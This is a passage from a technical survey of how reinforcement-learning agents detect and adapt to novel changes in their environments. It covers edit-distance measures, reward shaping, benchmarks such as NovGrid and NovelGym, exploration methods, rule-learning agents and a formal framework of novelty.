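Adapting to a change may take a lot of relearning or very little, and neither the drop nor the regret captures this. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes to measure the difficulty of adapting by how much the agent has to edit its own knowledge. The ideal measure, which Alspector takes from work by Chollet, is

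K(new program | old program) / K(new program)

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The old program is the shortest that performs optimally in the training situations, and the new program is the shortest that performs well enough after the novelty. The ratio K(new program | old program) / K(new program) is near 0 if the old program contains almost everything the agent needs and near 1 if it is no help.

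No algorithm can compute K for every input. Alspector therefore substitutes the length of a compressed file, such as one made with gzip, and suggests subtracting the old description's length from the new one's and dividing the result by the new one's length. Taken literally, this formula gives odd results. The key swap would score about 0, because replacing "yellow" with "blue" in the rule for the door hardly alters the length. Unlocking the door would score below 0, because it removes a condition. For descriptions made of entities and relations, Alspector proposes counting those that the agent has newly learned, which would include the link between the blue key and the door.

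The score also depends on how the agent stores its knowledge. The key swap takes one edit if the agent stores a rule about keys and doors, but it changes six of the 12 numbers in a table of optimal action values. An agent that stores only its policy makes no edits for the faulty lock or the dropped key, while an agent that stores a model of the world has to edit that model for both. Alspector's answer is to compare near-optimal descriptions, meaning the smallest ones that still perform well enough.

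Alspector then divides the edit distance by the agent's prior knowledge and experience, and calls the result "adaptability" in one equation and "difficulty of adaptation" in another. Alspector offers only hypothetical examples and says that both the theory behind the measure and its predictions still need work.

### Large reward changes that do no harm

Some changes to the reward leave every optimal policy optimal, however large they are. Ng, Harada and Russell described a whole class of them in 1999 under the name potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for the goal, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over an episode, the additions come to

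γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so the total is −Φ(s₀). All policies gain or lose the same amount from a given state, so their order stays the same.

Suppose Φ is 1 in the states where the agent holds the yellow key and 0 elsewhere. Taking the yellow key now earns 0.9, and opening the door earns 1 − 1 = 0. The loss of the door reward is as large a reward change as in the key swap, but the old policy still earns 0.9 from the start and is still optimal. If the designer also raises Φ by 5 in every state except the goal, all policies lose 5 from the start, so the drop is 5 and the regret is 0.

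A much smaller bonus can make the old policy suboptimal if the bonus is not potential-based. If every take-yellow command earns 0.2, even when the agent already has the key, the best policy repeats that command forever and collects 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The old policy collects 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. This is 0.2 more than before, so the drop is −0.2, but the regret is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some process in which it changes the optimal policy.

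### What an agent could work out for itself

The measures differ most in how much knowledge of M' they require. A designer who wrote both processes can calculate every measure except K. An agent that has learned M and is now acting in M' knows less about M' than the designer does.

| Measure | What it requires | Could the agent compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The old policy's value in M and M' | Yes, by keeping the old policy and averaging its returns |
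| Regret | The best value in M' as well | Only after solving M' |
| Simulation lemma | The largest reward and transition differences over all pairs | Only after trying every action in every state |
| Lecarpentier and colleagues' distance | Both processes and their optimal values | An upper estimate, which falls as the agent explores |
| Bisimulation distance | Both processes in full | Only after learning M' |
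| Representation edit distance | Near-optimal descriptions from before and after the change | Only after adapting, and then approximately |
| Test for reward shaping | Unchanged transitions, and the new reward for each of them | Yes, after trying every action in every state |

In the door example, the shaping test has four unknown potentials, one for each state before the goal. The agent can find them by trying the door in each state, and then check whether the other eight rewards fit.

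Estimating the drop takes comparatively little data. Under the faulty lock, the standard deviation of returns across episodes is about 0.11, so about 110 episodes are enough to estimate the drop with a standard error of 0.01. However, the regret can't be inferred from the drop. An agent that keeps its old policy has the same experience with the unlocked door as with the dropped key, although the regret is 0.1 in one case and 0 in the other.

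The key swap and the two-key door also look the same to the agent, since in both cases the yellow key alone no longer opens the door. Suppose the agent responds by learning to fetch both keys before it tries the door. This succeeds in both worlds and earns 0.81. That is the best the agent can do at the two-key door, but after the key swap a regret of 0.09 remains until the agent tries the blue key alone.

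## How do test environments inject changes, and how have agents coped?

To test how an agent responds to novelty, researchers train it in a simulated M, switch the simulation to M' without telling the agent, and record its rewards. Balloch and colleagues built NovGrid for these tests. It works with any of the small grid worlds in MiniGrid, an existing software package, so a researcher can add a novelty without writing a new environment.

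### How NovGrid makes the switch

MiniGrid builds a new grid at the start of every episode. It calls a function named reset, which calls another function to lay out the walls, doors, keys and goal. NovGrid puts a wrapper around this program, meaning a layer of code between the agent and the environment. The switch then works as follows:

1. The researcher gives the wrapper an environment and, if they wish, the number of the episode in which the novelty should begin.
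2. Until that episode, the wrapper leaves MiniGrid's two functions alone and the agent trains in M.
3. When the episode arrives, the wrapper substitutes a post-novelty version of each function.
4. The substitutes build the grid for that episode and all later ones, so the agent stays in M' from then on.

A programmer adds a novelty by writing a post-novelty grid function. For the key swap, this function builds a grid whose door accepts the other key. The grid looks the same as before, so the agent can learn of the change only by trying a key in the lock.

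The switch happens between episodes, so the lock never changes while the agent is carrying a key to the door. Because the wrapper counts episodes instead of steps, two agents with the same injection episode may have practiced for different numbers of steps, since an agent that learns quickly finishes its episodes sooner.

NovGrid includes the eleven sample novelties listed earlier. One is the key swap, named DoorKeyChange. In another, named Burdening, an agent might move at twice its usual speed when carrying nothing and at half speed when carrying a key.

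A shortcut can also harm performance at first. When the agent starts to move two squares per command, it can reach the goal in fewer commands, but Balloch and colleagues expect the old policy to have trouble controlling the faster movement. For example, an agent that used to stop beside the key after three commands would now run past it.

### Four measures, one with two definitions

NovGrid reports four measures of how well an agent adapts. Asymptotic adaptive performance is the score at which the agent settles after the novelty. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the agent takes to reach that score, so lower is better. One-shot adaptive performance is the score after a single episode in M'. Resilience describes how the old policy performs in M' before any learning, but its definition has changed.

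In the 2022 paper, resilience is the old policy's score in M' minus the score of an agent that acts at random there, so higher is better. In Balloch's dissertation, resilience is the drop in performance from the agent's best score before the novelty to its score afterwards without adaptation, so lower is better. The table applies both definitions to the door-and-key example, using discounted values from the no-key state as scores.

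| Change | Old policy in M' | Random policy in M' | Resilience, 2022 | Resilience, dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Key swap | 0 | 0.625 | −0.625 | 0.9 |
| Unlocked door | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Faulty lock | 0.818 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.082 |

By the 2022 definition, the agent is more resilient to the faulty lock than to the unlocked door, although only the faulty lock hurts its performance. This is because the unlocked door makes the task much easier for the random agent, which raises the baseline, while the faulty lock hurts the random agent more than the trained one. Balloch and colleagues note the baseline's rise in their description of shortcuts. The dissertation's definition avoids the problem, but readers comparing resilience scores from the two sources need to know that a good score is high in one and low in the other.

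### The 2022 baseline

Balloch and colleagues tested the measures on an agent that learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small updates. The agent trained in a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and a door. After 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, the environment changed which key opened the door. The agent had no special method for dealing with novelty and just kept learning.

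The agent's resilience was 0.0531. A random agent always scored 0 in this environment, so 0.0531 was also the old policy's score after the switch. After one more episode of learning, the agent scored 0.22, though with so little experience this may be largely luck. Its score took about 300,000 steps to settle at about 0.8, which was lower than before the switch. Balloch and colleagues offered the result as a lower bound for later agents to beat.

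### Crafting tasks with more to go wrong

The door task has only a few stages, so one change usually affects all or none of what the agent has to do. *NovelGridworlds*, a 2021 workshop paper by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, uses longer tasks inspired by the game Minecraft. In its four tasks, an agent collects materials and makes a bow or a pogo stick. In the hardest version, the agent turns logs into planks and planks into sticks, makes a tap to draw rubber from a tree, and assembles the pogo stick at a crafting table. The agent needs 11 planks in all, which takes three logs.

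Goel and colleagues sort each task's 12 novelties by whether they involve objects, the attributes of existing objects, or actions, and by whether they are beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant. One beneficial novelty doubles the number of logs from each tree, so the agent has to break two trees instead of three. A fence around the crafting table is detrimental because the agent has to break through it. A spring that appears in the grid but has no use is irrelevant. The harshest action novelty shuffles the effects of the agent's actions, so that the command to turn left might move it forward. Every action also has a cost, which lets researchers test planning programs as well as reinforcement learning agents.

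NovelGym, which several of the same researchers published in 2024, keeps the pogo-stick task but makes the environment easier to alter. A text file describes the objects, actions and recipes of the original world. To inject a novelty, the designer supplies a second file that adds to the first or overrides parts of it, and writes new code if an object or action needs it. Other characters, such as traders and a rival, can move around the grid and act in turn.

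Unlike NovGrid, NovelGym can give the agent new actions and new kinds of object. In principle, the agent's neural network grows to accommodate them, but for convenience Goel and colleagues reserved space in advance for two extra kinds of object and let the last two places in the action list change after a novelty. Adding "approach chest" to the list therefore doesn't test whether an agent could discover that such an action exists.

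NovelGridworlds and NovelGym don't always use novelty names and categories in the same way. The axe is a beneficial novelty in NovelGridworlds, because an agent that uses it gets twice as much from everything it breaks, but a detrimental one in NovelGym, because agents can no longer break trees without it.

Other groups based their environments on commercial games. Balloch and colleagues mention GNOME, a Monopoly simulator in which several players compete over a long game, and Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds whose episodes take far fewer steps.

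### Planning around an obstacle

Goel and colleagues used NovelGym to compare agents that plan with agents that only learn. The planning agents started with a hand-written description of the original world and a plan for making the pogo stick. If an action in the plan failed, the agent used PPO to search for a state from which it could resume the plan or skip ahead. The learning agents trained with PPO for 4 million steps in the original world, then continued training from the same neural network weights after the world changed. Each type also had a version with one of the prediction-error curiosity bonuses described earlier.

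The table gives the average number of steps each agent took to adapt, in thousands, over ten runs.

| Novelty | Planning | Planning with curiosity | Learning | Learning with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 68 | 71 | 114 | 169 |
| The trader deals only from one square further away | 96 | 103 | 351 | 227 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66 | 69 | 702 | 854 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 252 | 264 | 127 | 373 |
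| A chest holds all the ingredients | – | – | 24 | 24 |

Planning helped most with the fences, where it cut the time to adapt by about 90%. The planning agent only had to learn how to get past a fence, since the rest of its plan still worked. When the crafting table was on fire and an agent had to fetch a bucket of water to put it out, the plain learning agent needed about half as many steps as the planning agents. This contradicts Goel and colleagues' statement that the planning agents adapted faster to every novelty. The comparison also favours planning in general, because the planning agents received an accurate description of the original world, while the learning agents had to work it out.

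Curiosity had little effect on the planning agents. It reduced the learning agents' time to adapt to the trader from 351,000 steps to 227,000 but nearly tripled their time to adapt to the fire.

The success rate of both learning agents hardly fell when the chest appeared, so Goel and colleagues trained them for a fixed time, which was 24,000 steps in all ten runs. This equals five training periods of 4,800 steps each. To count as having adapted, an agent must meet several conditions, including a success rate of at least 90% over its last five periods. The 24,000 steps therefore don't measure how long the agents took to start using the chest.

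NovelGym also measures post-adaptation efficiency, which should show whether the learning agents used the chest at all. Goel and colleagues define it as the average time to finish the task before the novelty minus the average time afterwards, so higher numbers should be better, but they mark lower numbers as better in their results. The fences, which make the task longer, score as high as 169, so the published numbers are probably the time afterwards minus the time before. If so, the chest saved the learning agents only 3.0 to 3.5 steps on average. The chest should shorten the 13-step plan to about four steps: approach the chest, collect the ingredients, approach the crafting table and make the pogo stick. If each action takes at least one time step, the agents got at most about a third of the available saving.

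The planning agents have no results for the chest because nothing in their plan failed, so they never started learning. They kept making the pogo stick by the longer method.

### Does extra exploration help?

An agent that explores more might find such improvements and might recover faster from harmful changes. Balloch tested this idea with plain PPO and ten versions that each add an exploration method. He trained each agent until most runs had converged, which took 5 or 10 million steps, and then injected one of five novelties.

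DoorKeyChange is the familiar change of key. LavaNotSafe makes harmless lava deadly, and LavaProof makes deadly lava harmless. CrossingBarrier replaces solid walls with deadly lava. ThighIncrease enlarges a two-legged walker's thigh from 0.15 to 0.3 metres in a physics simulation. The table shows adaptive efficiency, in thousands of steps, for plain PPO and five of the exploration methods. Here, an agent counts as adapted when it reaches 95% of the maximum performance in M'.

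| Method | DoorKeyChange | LavaNotSafe | CrossingBarrier | ThighIncrease | LavaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1,500 | 2,560 | 648 | 3,400 | 20.5 |
| NoisyNets | 965 | 963 | 588 | 1,690 | 75.8 |
| RE3 | 1,210 | 896 | 414 | 4,320 | 20.5 |
| DIAYN | 1,520 | 3,650 | 543 | 1,660 | 58.0 |
| RND | 1,230 | 4,640 | 525 | 2,810 | 20.5 |
| ICM | 1,570 | 7,580 | 769 | 4,180 | 20.5 |

NoisyNets adds noise to the neural network's weights. RE3 rewards the agent for visiting many different states. DIAYN makes the policy depend on a random input, so that the agent learns several ways of behaving. RND gives a bonus in unfamiliar states, where one network fails to predict the output of another. ICM, the curiosity bonus from the NovelGym experiments, depends on how badly the agent predicts the effects of its actions.

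Balloch concludes that randomness and deliberate variety help agents adapt, and that a separate goal such as curiosity helps less. ICM was slower to adapt than plain PPO on all four harmful changes. He suggests that because ICM focuses on the agent's own actions, it may lead the agent to avoid a novelty that those actions didn't cause.

There is less evidence for these general principles than for particular methods. Only two of the ten methods, NoisyNets and DIAYN, count as random. DIAYN also counts as varied, yet it was no faster than plain PPO on DoorKeyChange and slower on LavaNotSafe. RND counts both as varied and as having a separate goal, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Of the ten methods, only NoisyNets beat plain PPO on all four harmful changes.

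Balloch also writes that methods differ less when a novelty makes the task harder. The results on CrossingBarrier fit this, since the slowest method took less than twice as long as the fastest. But on LavaNotSafe, ICM took more than eight times as long as RE3, the widest gap on any harmful change.

The averages leave out every run that failed to converge in M or in M'. A method that recovers in two runs out of ten, after a million steps each time, would therefore look better than one that always recovers after 1.5 million. Balloch's other main measure, transfer area under the curve, includes runs that never recover from the novelty:

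½ × (final score in M + average score in M' while adapting)

On DoorKeyChange, NoisyNets scores 0.813 and plain PPO 0.772. The gap of 0.041 is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.123 and 0.079.

### Why six methods took exactly 20,500 steps

On LavaProof, plain PPO and five of the exploration methods all have an adaptive efficiency of 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. Six different algorithms are very unlikely to have discovered the same shortcut at the same moment in every run. Balloch also reports that ICM and another method, GIRL, did not consistently find the shortcut, yet both have the 20,500 figure. DIAYN, which he says excelled at this task, appears much slower, at 58,000 steps.

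The 95% threshold probably explains this. In a similar maze in a later chapter of the dissertation, an agent that reaches the goal after t steps earns 1 − t/640. PPO scored 0.972 before the change, or a route of about 18 steps, and 0.991 once it had found the way across the lava, or about 6 steps. The new route is only a third as long, but the old one still scores above the threshold, which is 95% of 0.991, or 0.941. Any route of up to 37 steps would pass.

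An agent that never steps on the lava can therefore count as having adapted as soon as the software first calculates its score. That first calculation may happen at about 20,500 steps, since PPO programs commonly collect experience in batches of 2,048 steps, and ten such batches come to 20,480. If so, the methods with higher figures are those whose scores fell below the threshold for a while, perhaps because the agents were exploring.

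The threshold detects a shortcut only if the environment penalizes delay enough. In the door example with γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps fetching the key for an unlocked door earns 0.9 out of a possible 1 and falls short of the 0.95 threshold. With γ = 0.99, the same behaviour earns 0.99 and passes.

A better test would measure how much of the possible improvement the agent has achieved. In the lava maze, the score can rise from 0.972 to 0.991, so an agent would need a score of 0.990 to achieve 95% of that improvement. No agent could reach that score by keeping to the old route. The test requires knowing the best possible score in M', which the maze's designer can calculate.

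The transfer measure doesn't solve the problem either, because the two routes earn similar rewards. DIAYN scores 0.970 on LavaProof and plain PPO scores 0.966. The measure does show that NoisyNets failed, with a score of only 0.769 and a spread of 0.336. Since the old route remained open, this suggests that in some runs the constant noise made the agent lose a solution it already had.

### An agent that writes down the rules

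Exploration supplies new experience, but an agent also has to decide how much of its old knowledge to change. Balloch's WorldCloner keeps that knowledge in a neural network trained with PPO, which chooses actions, and a separate set of rules, which predicts their effects. Each rule gives the conditions under which an action has a certain effect. A condition is a range of values for a feature such as the agent's position, or a list of values for a feature such as colour.

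After each action, the program compares what happened with its rules and takes one of four steps:

1. If a rule already predicts the outcome, the program changes nothing.
2. If a rule has the right action and effect but its conditions are too narrow, the program widens them.
3. If a rule predicts a different effect, the program splits its conditions to leave out the present case.
4. If no rule fits, the program writes a new one for exactly this case.

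When the rules and the policy are good enough, WorldCloner stops learning and watches for failures. It resumes learning if a rule fails twice in a row or if predictions repeatedly fail in the same state. Balloch chose two failures as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. If a lock jammed one time in ten, two attempts in a row would still both fail one time in a hundred.

After the key swap, WorldCloner carries the yellow key to the door, but the door stays shut. This contradicts the rule that the yellow key opens the door, so the program deletes the rule and records that the action has no effect. The agent then trains on episodes simulated from the updated rules. The yellow key never opens the door in these simulations, so the policy gradually stops favouring that route. The agent begins to act more randomly and eventually tries the blue key. The program adds a rule that the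 blue key opens the door, and the agent can then practise the new solution in simulation too.

The rules aren't perfect, so 60% of the policy's training data came from the real environment and 40% from simulation. With a larger share of simulated data, the agent never fully regained its earlier performance.

Balloch compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, which also learns to predict its environment but uses a neural network instead of rules. DreamerV2 trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. All tests used 8 × 8 grids, and the results are averages of three runs.

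| Novelty | Measure | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different key | Steps in the real environment | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Different key | Policy updates | 2,250,000 | 382,000,000 | 1,630,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | Steps in the real environment | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | Policy updates | 2,080,000 | 756,000,000 | 1,780,000 |
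| Lava becomes safe | Steps in the real environment | 139,000 | Failed | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | Policy updates | 139,000 | Failed | 138,000 |

Imagination roughly halved the time to adapt to deadly lava, whichever form it took. To adapt to the different key, DreamerV2 needed a little over half as many real steps as WorldCloner, but made more than 200 times as many policy updates. Which is more efficient depends on whether real experience or computation is harder to get. Real steps probably matter more for a robot that could break something.

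DreamerV2 never found the way across the safe lava, even after 2.5 million steps. Balloch attributes this to its training entirely on imagined experience. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy avoided lava both in imagination and in the real maze, and the agent never gathered evidence that the model was wrong. An agent that trains partly on real experience may step on the lava by accident and learn from it, but PPO and WorldCloner still took more than 25,000 steps to react.

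Balloch's definition doesn't by itself explain the adaptation times for PPO and WorldCloner on safe lava. Under that definition, an agent has adapted when its average score over ten steps reaches 95% of its final level, and both agents were already above that threshold with their old routes. Either their scores first fell below the threshold, or the times were measured with a stricter criterion. DreamerV2's old score of 0.965 was also above the threshold, so by this definition it would have adapted immediately.

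WorldCloner had an advantage because its rule program could read the type, colour and position of each object and whether a door was locked. The grids also contained no chance events, and in an empty grid the program learned to predict almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps. Balloch acknowledges that WorldCloner has no performance guarantees and that a complex machine would probably need a very large number of rules.

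Absolute adaptation times also vary widely between experiments. PPO took about 300,000 steps to adapt to a different key in the 2022 baseline, 1.5 million in the exploration study and 2.25 million in the WorldCloner tests. The experiments differed in how much the agent had trained beforehand, and the grid was 6 × 6 in the baseline but 8 × 8 in the WorldCloner tests. A new agent's time therefore means little unless researchers also run older agents in the same set-up.

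Balloch also tried to improve Dreamer without adding rules. As an agent settles on a policy, it collects more and more data about the few states it visits, and its model becomes less reliable elsewhere. His method, DOPS, selects different stored experience for training the model than for training the policy. He tested it on the simulated walker by changing its thigh length, with five runs for each method. When the thigh became shorter, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as Dreamer's usual random selection. An existing method, Curious Replay, did about equally well, but DOPS learned the original task in about half as many steps as Curious Replay.

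### Detecting a change from failed predictions

WorldCloner can detect when a rule has failed because each rule makes a definite prediction. A neural model's predictions are always slightly wrong, so the designer usually has to choose how large an error counts as a novelty, which is difficult when nobody knows what the novelty will be. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require this threshold.

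The test uses DreamerV2's own parts. At each step, the model predicts a compressed description z of the present situation from its memory h of what has happened so far. It then sees the image x and revises that prediction. The test also asks the model for two handicapped predictions, one from the image with an empty memory h₀, and one from the empty memory alone. Write KL(p, q) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction q is from p. The situation counts as normal as long as

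KL(p(z | h, x), p(z | h)) ≤ KL(p(z | h, x), p(z | h₀)) − KL(p(z | h, x), p(z | h₀, x))

The left side measures how much the image surprised the model, and the right side measures how much the image improves a prediction made without memory. In a familiar world, memory predicts the next situation well, so the surprise is smaller than the improvement. A novelty can reverse this, because memory then leads to wrong predictions.

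Suppose z records only whether the door is open, and the agent has just used the yellow key. The model gives the door a 99% chance of being open from memory alone, and a 50% chance with no information. It is 95% sure of what an image of the door shows when given only the image, and 99% sure when given both memory and image. If the door is open, the surprise is 0 and the right side is about 0.61, so the test detects no novelty. If the keys have been swapped and the door is still shut, the surprise rises to about 4.5 while the right side stays at 0.61, so the test detects a novelty.

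Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on changed versions of MiniGrid, Atari games and simulated robots, running 300 episodes for each change. They compared it with two baselines: RIQN, which makes several predictions of each observation and adds up the errors over time, and a simpler test of their own based on differences between predicted images. Both baselines need a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each environment.

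The new test had a false alarm rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate was 52% in the door-and-key grid and averaged 31% on the Atari games. In the grid, the new test detected a missing door after 0.12 steps on average and swapped action effects almost immediately.

Changes in a robot's physics were harder to detect. When the damping in the joints of a simulated four-legged robot changed, the test took 90 to 113 steps to respond. Its scores barely separated changed from unchanged situations, with a result of 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. RIQN did no better on the two physics changes, at 0.43 and 0.49. The method's performance also depends on the type of model. With a model built on a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, it took 3 to 13 steps to detect changes in the Atari game Freeway that it had detected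 at once with DreamerV2.

These delays start at the first step where the change is observable, so they exclude the time an agent takes to reach the changed part of the world. Fast detection would therefore not have helped DreamerV2 find the safe lava.

Another experiment shows that failed predictions don't always mean the world has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always crossed a grid from left to right, so it never saw the back of the door. They then disabled the goal and started the agent on the right. The test often reacted to the back of the door, which had been there all along, and its accuracy at detecting contact with the disabled goal was only 0.49. When the agent had trained from both sides, accuracy rose to 0.91. The researchers could make this fix because they knew which view the agent had missed, but they point out that designers can't count on such knowledge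 when a novelty is unforeseeable.

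## How does novelty theory built for classifiers apply to a decision process?

An agent that finds the yellow key useless has to notice that a familiar action has a new effect. Computer vision researchers had already studied a simpler task, in which a program has to recognize when a single image shows something unfamiliar. Their work led to a general theory of novelty, intended to cover agents as well as classifiers.

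### Inputs from unfamiliar classes

In closed-set recognition, every class that appears in testing also appears in training. In open-set recognition, testing includes classes that were absent from training, so the classifier needs the option of answering "unknown". Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), offered what they call the first formal definition of the problem. They measure how open a problem is by

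openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

where the target classes are those the classifier has to identify. With 10 classes of each kind, openness is 0. If 20 more classes turn up in testing, it is 1 − √(20/40) = 0.29.

Suppose the agent in the door example uses a classifier to tell keys apart by hue, on the usual scale where yellow is about 60 and blue about 240. The training keys have hues of 50 to 70 and 230 to 250. A classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups puts it at 150 and labels everything below that yellow, including a green key with a hue of 120 and a red key with a hue of 0. Red is further from the boundary than any real yellow, so a classifier that uses this distance as its confidence gives the red key a higher score than any real yellow key. Boult makes the general point in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that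 a learning system can be confident about unknown inputs, so rejecting uncertain inputs does not catch all the unknown ones.

Scheirer and colleagues address this by penalizing a classifier for applying a label in open space, the region far from its training data. Open space risk is the fraction of the positively labelled region that is open space. If we count every hue outside the training range as open space, the label "yellow" covers 150 units of hue, of which 130 are open, so the risk is 0.87. A classifier that accepted only hues from 40 to 80 would have a risk of 0.5 and would reject both the green key and the red one. Their method seeks the classifier that minimizes the sum of open space risk and a multiple of the training error. Bendale (2016) extended the approach to deep networks with OpenMax, a network layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class.

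These methods evaluate one input at a time, which is not enough to detect the key swap. After the swap, the agent sees that it has no key, then that it has a yellow key, then that it still has one. It has seen each of these situations many times before, and only the last transition is new.

### World, observation and agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), set out a framework meant to cover both kinds of problem. It has the following parts:

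- The world state w contains everything relevant to the task, including things the agent can't observe.
- The perceptual operator turns the world state into an observation x. It includes the sensors and any processing that takes place outside the agent.
- The state recognition function takes the observation and the agent's internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action.
- The transition function takes the world state and the action, and returns the next world state, possibly at random.
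- The experience tensor E is the record of every world state so far. It is not the agent's memory. Only an oracle, meaning an observer with full knowledge, can consult it.

Novelty then depends on dissimilarity, a non-negative score of how different two worlds are for the task. The score need not be a distance in the mathematical sense, and it may be zero for two states that differ only in ways that don't matter. There is one dissimilarity for the world, D_w, with a threshold δ_w, and one for observations, D_o, with a threshold δ_o. A world state w' is a world novelty at time t if

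min over w in Eₜ₋₁ of D_w(w, w') > δ_w

Because of the minimum, w' is novel only if it differs enough from every state in the record. Observation novelty has the same definition, with D_o and δ_o. Agent novelty occurs when the recognition function can't match the observation to any of the agent's internal states, or puts the agent in a state reserved for novel inputs. If the agent mistakes a red key for a yellow one, there is no agent novelty.

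The framework leaves the spaces, dissimilarities and thresholds open, and each choice gives a different theory. Boult and colleagues call these theories implicit because they test whether a state is novel but don't provide a way to generate novel states, just as the equation of a circle tests whether a point lies on the circle. They argue that a constructive theory, of the kind Langley asked for, must be incomplete, because a list of worlds and the transformations between them is itself a closed world. The objection also applies to T-SAL, since its edits can't produce some worlds. However, a researcher who needs a test environment has to construct one, and a dissimilarity function doesn't help with that.

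In this framework, the regret of a single action is its loss minus the loss from the best action in the same situation. World regret is calculated with full knowledge of the world state. Observation regret compares the agent with an oracle or with the best agent that has the same observations. Boult and colleagues also define agent regret, which may be higher than observation regret if the agent is a poor one.

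### Names for the combinations

The three kinds of novelty can occur together or separately, and Boult and colleagues name several combinations. Most of the examples in the table come from *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), which applies the framework to classifiers that label what people are doing in video clips.

| Subtype | Definition | Example |
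|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty together | The classifier correctly flags its first clip of somebody blow-drying hair |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | Something off camera makes a whole team stop and stare |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A sensor error shifts the colours |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | A clip shows a hair iron, but the classifier sees only somebody brushing hair |
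| Managed | World novelty that causes little regret | The push in CartPole is stronger than before |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | A dancer's new shirt makes the classifier report a new activity |

Researchers disagree about what nuisance novelty means, and the table gives Boult and colleagues' version. Their usage also varies a little. They define managed novelty as a world novelty with low agent regret, but when they cross-tabulate the subtypes, they assign the label by world and observation regret. There they also include a "managed faux" novelty, which involves no world novelty, and label a case in which nothing is new "no novelty nuisance".

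Sensor faults are hard to classify because the 2021 paper and a preprint of it treat them differently. In the paper, the world state includes the settings of the agent's hardware, so a camera that starts to show yellow keys as blue puts the world in a new state and can cause a world novelty. In the preprint, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), the perceptual operator itself changes over time, so the same fault leaves the world unchanged and is a faux novelty.

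### An agent whose only action is to report a label

Boult and colleagues fit classifiers into the framework by treating a classifier's answer as its action. Reporting "dancing" or "unknown" is an action, just as take-yellow and open are actions for an agent in an MDP. The table compares a video classifier with the door example and CartPole, the pole-balancing task.

| Part | Video classifier | CartPole | Door example |
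|---|---|---|---|
| World state | The activity and its true label | Motion of cart and pole, gravity, masses, forces | Keys in hand, and how the keys and lock work |
| Observation | The video | Motion of cart and pole | Keys in hand |
| Action | Report a label | Push left or right | Take-yellow, take-blue or open |
| What decides the next state | The order in which the evaluator shows the clips | Physics and the push | The rules and the action |

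The main difference, shown in the last row, is that an agent's actions in a decision process determine which states it reaches, so it may never come near the part of the world that has changed. In Prijatelj and colleagues' tests, the evaluator shows the same clips whatever the classifier outputs, so a classifier that labels every clip "dancing" still receives the first clip of blow-drying.

Classifiers may not recognize novel inputs, even when those inputs arrive regardless of what the classifier does. Prijatelj and colleagues started with 409 activities and introduced new ones in ten batches. One classifier received the correct labels after every batch but kept labelling nearly every clip as known, so its accuracy was close to the share of clips that were known, which was 84% of the training clips in the first batch. When they changed the look of familiar clips, for example by rotating them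 or inverting their colours, two leading video networks became less accurate, although the activities were the same.

Prijatelj and colleagues mention one way a classifier's situation could resemble an agent's. If a novelty occurs outside the camera's view, shifting the view might later confirm it. In a decision process, every action can shift the view this way.

### Gravity as part of the state

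The agent in CartPole observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every 0.02 seconds it pushes the cart left or right, and it fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A textbook MDP would use the four observed numbers as the state and build gravity into the transition function P. An increase in gravity would then change P without changing the state space S.

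Boult and colleagues instead include gravity in the world state, along with the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, the force of a push, and any sideways force on the cart. The perceptual operator returns only the four numbers. Stronger gravity then puts the agent in a world state it has never been in before, and a single transition function covers every value of gravity. The earlier version of the door example worked the same way, with each state recording which key fits the lock.

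This lets researchers compare a changed process with old experience much as they would compare a new image with old ones. But, as with the earlier rewritings, somebody has to list the parameters first. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that a real world may change in ways that violate even the oracle's assumptions, in which case the transition function no longer gives the next state.

### The dissimilarity formula

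The simplest dissimilarity would be the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two world states, but Boult and colleagues point out that it depends on the units. If the pole grows from 1 metre to 1.5, the squared difference is 0.25 in metres and 2,500 in centimetres. The distance also doesn't reflect how much each parameter matters, and it is positive for two states of the same world that differ only in where the pole starts.

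They therefore compare what happens next in the two worlds. With words in place of some of their symbols, the formula is

D_o(w, w') = E[ ( obs(next(set(w, x'ₜ), a∗ₜ)) − obs(next(set(w', x'ₜ), a∗ₜ)) )² ]

Here w is the original world and w' the changed one. We can read the formula from the inside out:

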